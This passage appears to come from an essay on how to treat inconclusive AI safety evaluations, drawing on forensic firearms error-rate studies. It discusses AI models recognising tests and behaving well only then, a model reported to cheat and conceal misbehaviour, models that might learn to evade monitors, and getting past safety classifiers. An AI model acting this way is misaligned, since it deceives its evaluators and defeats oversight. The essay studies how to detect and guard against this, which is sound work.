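| A company releases a model | 100,000 | 2,000 | Classifiers and vetted access, which cost 200 and prevent 90 percent of the harm |

The expected costs are then:

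| | Go ahead | Restrict | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the document | **0.5** | 1 | 9.5 |
| Delete the database | 50 | **1.5** | 9.5 |
| Release the model | 5,000 | **700** | 1,900 |

The company can let the edit go ahead, but its best option for the deletion is to make it reversible. Some actions, such as sending customers' records to an outside address, can't be made reversible, and the best option is then to block them.

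Restricting the release is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 0.2 and 15 percent. Below that range an open release has a lower expected loss, and above it withholding the model does. This is a strong argument for restriction as the default after an inconclusive evaluation, when nobody can say whether the chance is 1 percent or 10. The developer only has to be fairly confident that it falls within the range.

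The range depends on how well the restriction works. If the classifiers prevented half of the harm instead of 90 percent, restriction would be the best choice only between 0.4 and 3.5 percent, and at 5 percent the company should withhold the model. An inconclusive result is also a much stronger reason to withhold a model's weights than to withhold access to a model that runs on the company's own servers. The company can withdraw a model it hosts, although it can't undo harm that has already happened. Once it has published the weights, it can't take them back, and other people can remove the safeguards.

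### If no test can rule danger out

A practical objection to a strict default is that if every unclear result counts as dangerous, every new model will fail. Tests for dangerous skills become too easy as models improve, and a saturated test can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview saturated many of its most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. The strict default would then amount to a permanent ban on new models, and companies would probably abandon it rather than accept that.

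A company can treat a model as dangerous and still release it. Anthropic released Opus 4 to customers on the day the model's stricter safeguards took effect. Safeguards do make a model less useful, increasingly so as companies apply them to more subjects. Anthropic accepts that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Users still lose far less this way than they would if they couldn't use the model at all.

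Another reply is that automated tests usually saturate before harder ones. In the biology tests for Mythos Preview, the model did well on nearly all the automated evaluations related to known weapons. Anthropic also asked biology PhD graduates to use the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. All their plans had critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones, so this trial could still distinguish the model from an expert. Such trials are slow and expensive, however, and sooner or later a model may reach the experts' level in them too. The result would then be clear, because it would show that the model has the capability.

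Developers can also assume that a model has the dangerous capability and base their safety argument on its safeguards, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows. That argument depends on whether an attacker could get dangerous help from the model in practice, which testers can study even when every skill test is saturated. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours.

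This reply works best for misuse by outsiders, where a classifier stands between the user and the model. It is weaker for sabotage by the model itself, because a capable model might also influence the evidence about its safeguards. Tests of safeguards can be inconclusive too. After the public challenge, Anthropic deployed different classifiers, which were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. It acknowledged that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the results implied.

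## How a third outcome can be abused

The person who declares a result inconclusive may gain from it. A wrong verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can later embarrass whoever gave it, but "cannot determine" is hard to prove wrong. Critics of a third outcome therefore expect people to overuse it. An examiner could choose it to keep a clean record, and a company could choose it to avoid a verdict that would delay a product. An AI system that recognises a test could also behave in a way that leaves its testers with no useful evidence.

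Forensic scientists know this problem well, because they have argued for years about how to count inconclusive comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases.

### Three verdicts on a cartridge case

When a gun fires, its parts press and scrape marks into the metal cartridge case, and the barrel scratches the bullet. An examiner looks at marks from a crime scene under a microscope and compares them with marks from a suspect's gun. Class characteristics, such as calibre, are the same for every gun of one design. Individual characteristics are fine marks that examiners attribute to one particular gun. The Association of Firearm and Toolmark Examiners (AFTE), the leading professional body, defines three main verdicts:

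- Identification: the marks agree more closely than marks from two different guns could.
- Elimination: the class or individual characteristics disagree significantly.
- Inconclusive: the class characteristics agree, but the individual ones support neither of the other verdicts. They may show some agreement, some disagreement, or too little of either to judge.

Examiners have a separate label, "unsuitable", for items they cannot use, which correspond to uninterpretable results in the medical terminology. Inconclusive verdicts with some agreement and those with some disagreement are both closer to intermediate results, but they point in opposite directions. Some laboratories do not let examiners state which kind they mean.

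Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, tested 218 examiners for Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Each examiner received 15 sets of cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of the same model. In every set, three cases came from one known gun, and the examiner had to decide whether a fourth came from the same gun, as it did in five of the sets.

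| Verdict | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

Baldwin and colleagues' Ames study reports a false-positive rate of 1.0 percent, calculated by including the 735 inconclusive verdicts in the total but not counting them as errors. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) summarises an analysis by Hofmann and colleagues that compared four ways of counting such verdicts. The four methods give very different results when applied to the Ames figures.

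| Inconclusive verdicts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 4 of 1,090 (0.4%) |
| Excluded | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) | 4 of 1,079 (0.4%) |
| Counted as eliminations | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,090 (1.4%) |
| Counted as errors | 757 of 2,178 (34.8%) | 15 of 1,090 (1.4%) |

A prosecutor could accurately tell a jury that examiners wrongly link a cartridge case to a gun about once in 100 comparisons. A defence lawyer could reply, just as accurately, that when a cartridge case came from a different gun, examiners failed to say so more than a third of the time.

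Of the 735 inconclusive verdicts, 450 came from 45 of the 218 examiners, who answered "inconclusive" for all ten of their different-gun sets. Another 96 examiners never gave that answer for different guns. Baldwin and colleagues had assigned the sets at random, so the examiners' habits and their laboratories' rules are a more likely explanation than differences between the cartridge cases. Some participants said that their rules did not allow an elimination when the guns and ammunition were of the same type. The 96 used "elimination" even when they had only found too little matching detail for an identification, so the two groups may often have made the same observation and reported it differently.

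Across all examiners, an inconclusive verdict was strong evidence that the guns were different. It occurred in 1 percent of same-gun sets and 34 percent of different-gun sets, a likelihood ratio of 0.03. If the chance of the same gun was 50 percent before the verdict, it was about 3 percent afterwards. But this average fits few individual examiners. From one of the 45 examiners, "inconclusive" meant much the same as "elimination". The 96 gave no inconclusive verdicts in about 960 comparisons of different guns, so an inconclusive verdict from one of them would be no evidence of a different gun.

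*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found a similar imbalance among 228 examiners. The examiners' definite verdicts were right more than 99 percent of the time for both same-gun and different-gun pairs. When inconclusive verdicts are included in the total, examiners correctly identified 93.4 percent of same-gun pairs but correctly ruled out a match for only 63.5 percent of different-gun pairs. Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence because they tend to support innocence.

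Overuse of inconclusive verdicts therefore mostly harms the defence. An innocent suspect needs an elimination, and an inconclusive verdict does not rule out the suspect's gun. Cramer (2023), in *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, quotes a complaint that experts are failing to report evidence that favours the defence.

### Whether "inconclusive" can be a mistake

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive decision can be correct or incorrect. A firearms examiner who answers "inconclusive" when the marks are good enough for a verdict has made an error, and so has one who names a gun from poor marks. To decide which marks are good enough, Dror and Scurich suggest using a panel of independent experts or the consensus among the examiners in a study.

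Arkes and Koehler reply, in Swofford and colleagues' summary, that "inconclusive" describes the evidence, not the gun. An examiner who gives that verdict has not said whether the cartridge case came from the suspect's gun, so the verdict cannot contradict the truth. Weller and Morris also object to the panel, because it would measure whether examiners agree with each other, not whether they are right. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) defends the verdict with decision theory, the approach behind Chow's rule for abstaining.

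Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology show the problem with stopping at that reply. They imagine a method that returns "inconclusive" for every comparison. It never makes a false identification or a false elimination, so both error rates are zero, the same as for a method that is always right. They propose assessing two things separately. The first is how well the method distinguishes same-gun from different-gun pairs, which can be judged from the full table of verdicts without labelling the inconclusive ones right or wrong. The second is whether the examiner followed the method. An inconclusive verdict can be "inappropriate" in this second sense if the evidence met the method's own criteria for a definite answer.

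This settles most of the dispute in principle. An examiner can be wrong to answer "I can't tell", even though that answer is not a false statement about a gun. In practice, judging whether the examiner was wrong requires a method with criteria that someone can check. Scurich and Albright (2026) point out in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that firearms examiners have no clear, quantifiable criteria for when marks agree enough for a definite conclusion.

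A commercial proficiency test from 2023 shows how much the false-positive rate depends on how inconclusive verdicts are counted. About 280 examiners compared four questioned bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, and three came from a single other gun. For those three, the examiners gave 161 identifications, 407 inconclusive verdicts and 272 eliminations. The false-positive rate is 19 percent if inconclusive verdicts are included in the total, 37 percent if they are excluded, and 68 percent if they are counted as errors. The testing company scored "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer.

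Each side of the dispute can find support in this test. The fourth bullet came from a completely different type of gun, and 275 examiners eliminated it, but three called it inconclusive. It is hard to believe that those three lacked sufficient evidence. But for the other bullets, "inconclusive" was sometimes reasonable. An examiner at a laboratory that bought two copies of the test judged that the bullets had adequate marks in one copy but not in the other.

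The test also shows the danger of forbidding "inconclusive" as an answer. One examiner had planned to report it but believed the laboratory no longer allowed it, and so chose the nearest definite verdict. According to an AFTE committee that looked into the errors, such misunderstandings led some examiners to guess.

### Examiners who know it is a test

If examiners answer "inconclusive" to protect themselves, we should expect them to do it more often when they know their answers will be scored, as they do in most studies. For example, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) estimated false-positive rates below 1 percent from 173 volunteers, who could have avoided any error by answering "inconclusive".

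Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to test its examiners without their knowledge by mixing mock evidence into their ordinary work. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes how some examiners recognised the tests, in one case because a supposedly new gun smelled too old. An examiner who spotted a test won a gift card, and one who wrongly suspected a real case owed the director a dollar. A 2025 analysis by Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's director, found that examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive".

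This is the most direct evidence available on the question, but it is limited. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests, so part of the difference could come from who those three were. The laboratory set up the programme for quality control, not to study test recognition. The journal's editor told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation after concerns about the paper, and other researchers dispute the paper's conclusions. The director doubts that results from so few people apply to the roughly 900 examiners in the country.

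Comparisons between studies and casework are weaker still. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) reports that examiners put their inconclusive rate in casework at 20 percent. Scurich's 2025 paper contrasts this with rates above 50 percent in studies. But the rate in the Ames study was 23 percent (746 of 3,268 comparisons), and it could have been anywhere from 1 to 34 percent with a different mix of same-gun and different-gun sets. The 20 percent figure is also the examiners' own estimate.

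The blind tests in Houston suggest the same thing. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, reports that 40 percent of verdicts in 51 blind cases were inconclusive, rising to 74 percent when the right answer was elimination. Most of those examiners presumably thought they were doing ordinary work, yet their rate was double the survey's. The mix of cases, or inaccurate estimates in the survey, could produce a gap of that size even if no examiner chose "inconclusive" to avoid the risk of a wrong answer.

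### Developers and evaluators

An AI developer has a stronger motive than a firearms examiner to call a result inconclusive, because the developer often runs the test, interprets it and sells the product. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer's own policy may require new safeguards or a delay. An inconclusive result may require only more research, as it did after Claude Mythos 5.1's influence-campaign test. Anthropic had a good reason for doubt in that case, but a developer with a bad reason could have reported the same result, and outsiders could not tell the difference from the word "inconclusive" alone.

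The default action determines who gains from an inconclusive result. If a developer may release a model after an inconclusive test, it gains from tests that are too small, too easy or too artificial to count against the model. It can keep the result inconclusive without falsifying anything, simply by never running a larger test. If restrictions stay in place until a test clears the model, the developer is instead tempted to label doubtful runs "safe", while a competitor or critic who wants the model held back has a motive to keep the results inconclusive.

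Outside evaluators have a less obvious reason to prefer an inconclusive result. It avoids both the dispute that calling a model dangerous would start with the developer, whose cooperation they need for the next model, and the blame they could face if they called it safe and something went wrong. The remedy is to show the working, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol when it published all three time horizons and still drew a conclusion about the risk. Readers can disagree with that conclusion, which they couldn't do if METR had published only the word "inconclusive".

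### When the model recognises the test

Firearms examiners seem to give more inconclusive verdicts when they recognise a test, and anyone can count those verdicts. Counting inconclusive results may not reveal that a model has recognised a test, because the model can behave well and produce a clean result that is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

In the earlier invented example, a safe system passes a test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent. If the unsafe system behaves exactly like the safe one whenever it recognises the test, a pass's value as evidence of safety depends on how often that recognition occurs.

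| Tests the unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass, for safety | Likelihood ratio of a failure, for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.2 | 14 |
| Half | 63% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Nine in ten | 89% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| All | 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, a pass is an indeterminate result in the strict medical sense, though the evaluator still reports it as "passed". A failure keeps much of its value as evidence for longer, so test recognition is a better reason to doubt good results than bad ones.

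Some recent models appear to recognise tests. The audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 described earlier found signs of this, and METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Neither finding shows how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer such problems, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. On its own, this reasoning means that behaviour in the test tells evaluators little, because both good and bad behaviour can be alarming. METR's answer is that evaluators need other evidence. It considers it impossible to find out through a traditional pre-release test whether models are merely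 getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Developers can misuse test recognition too. A company could dismiss a bad result by saying the model knew the situation was artificial and was only playing along. That may sometimes be true, but if the company discards failures for this reason and keeps passes from runs in which the model was just as suspicious, it biases the result in its own favour. Under a fair rule, the company would measure the model's suspicion in the same way for every run, whatever the outcome, and report the results with and without the runs in which the model was suspicious.

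### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Mixing in cases with known answers is the check on overuse of inconclusive verdicts with the best evidence behind it. It measures overuse directly, because any inconclusive verdict on a known case with sufficient evidence is a missed answer. A working laboratory in Houston has run such a programme for years, though some people there spotted the planted cases.

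An AI company can test whether a monitor abstains when it should by planting runs among the ones it reviews. Suppose the company plants 200 runs with complete logs and known answers, and another 100 from which it has removed the decisive lines. If the monitor abstains on 30 of the 200, it abstains needlessly 15 percent of the time. If it abstains on only 60 of the 100, it gives a verdict in 40 percent of the cases where it should have abstained. The company needs both figures, since a monitor that always abstained would score perfectly on the second set. Real runs that investigators have since resolved work better than invented ones, because a model judge is less likely to recognise them as tests.

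Some evidence supports outside review, provided the reviewer does not know the first verdict. Scurich and Albright found only one empirical study of second opinions in firearms work. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when that examiner had not seen the first one's conclusion. The study used real casework, so it can't show which examiner was right, but it suggests that reviewers who know the first verdict tend to go along with it. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that the Houston laboratory requires examiners to record the reason for an inconclusive decision and has a second examiner check it. Reviewers of an AI evaluation could start from the logs and read the developer's verdict last.

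A reviewer also has to be free to publish. OpenAI reviewed METR's post and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. A majority of reviewers is not always a safeguard either. In the 2023 bullet test, the most common answer was "inconclusive", and the scoring rule therefore counted it as correct.

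Publishing inconclusive rates by cause and by system exposes patterns that an overall rate can hide. The Ames study's overall rate of 23 percent hides both the gap between same-gun and different-gun sets and the split between the 45 examiners and the 96. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) advises against summarising its results by overall rates, because the rates vary so much with the conditions. Publication may not change anyone's behaviour, though. A high rate also doesn't prove abuse, since one system may face harder cases than another. Giving several monitors the same runs would rule out that explanation.

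Publishing worst-case bounds alongside the unsafe rate removes much of the incentive to relabel unsafe runs as inconclusive. Suppose a developer finds 30 unsafe runs among 1,000 and moves 20 of them to "inconclusive". The unsafe rate among conclusive runs drops from 3 percent to about 1 percent, but the upper bound stays at 3 percent because it counts every inconclusive run as unsafe. The relabelling therefore doesn't help the developer if the release decision depends on the upper bound. The developer could still lower the bound by relabelling the 20 runs as "safe", so this safeguard works only alongside planted cases or outside review.

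Fixing the criteria in advance may not prevent abuse if their wording leaves room for judgment. In the Ames study, every examiner worked from the same written scale, yet 45 of them answered "inconclusive" ten times out of ten and 96 never did. A phrase like "insufficient for an identification" leaves the important judgment to whoever applies it. Criteria work better when a program can check them, for example whether the log has a gap or whether the confidence interval contains the threshold.

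In *How to make better forensic decisions*, Scurich and Albright recommend handling middling evidence by asking examiners for a confidence rating on every comparison. They reason that an examiner who may answer "inconclusive" is using two thresholds, as in Chow's rule. Ratings would let a laboratory see where each examiner has put those thresholds. But an evaluator could still choose a test that can never return the unwelcome verdict, so the evaluator should also state beforehand which verdicts the test can reach.

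The case for penalizing inconclusive verdicts is mostly theoretical. The 2023 bullet test had no such penalty, so an examiner who was 95 percent sure of an elimination, and who expected the company to accept "inconclusive", would have got a better expected score by choosing it. If examiners lost ten points for an error and one for an inconclusive verdict, the same examiner should report the elimination, and should abstain only when the chance of error was above 10 percent. With a penalty of more than five points for an inconclusive verdict, guessing would always be the better choice when there were two possible answers, which is the same result as under the laboratory rule that one examiner imagined.

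Penalizing evaluators for inconclusive results encourages them to force a verdict. Keeping the model restricted after such a result puts the burden on the developer instead, and the developer can fund a better test.

A deadline for resolving the result has the least evidence behind it. It would at least prevent an evaluation from staying "inconclusive" indefinitely while people use the model, and oblige the developer to say what further evidence it is waiting for. But an evaluator who has to give a verdict on the last day without enough evidence can only guess, so passing the deadline should trigger a default action and leave the recorded result as "inconclusive". The default has to be one that the developer would rather avoid, because if the model becomes freely available when the deadline passes, the developer can simply wait.
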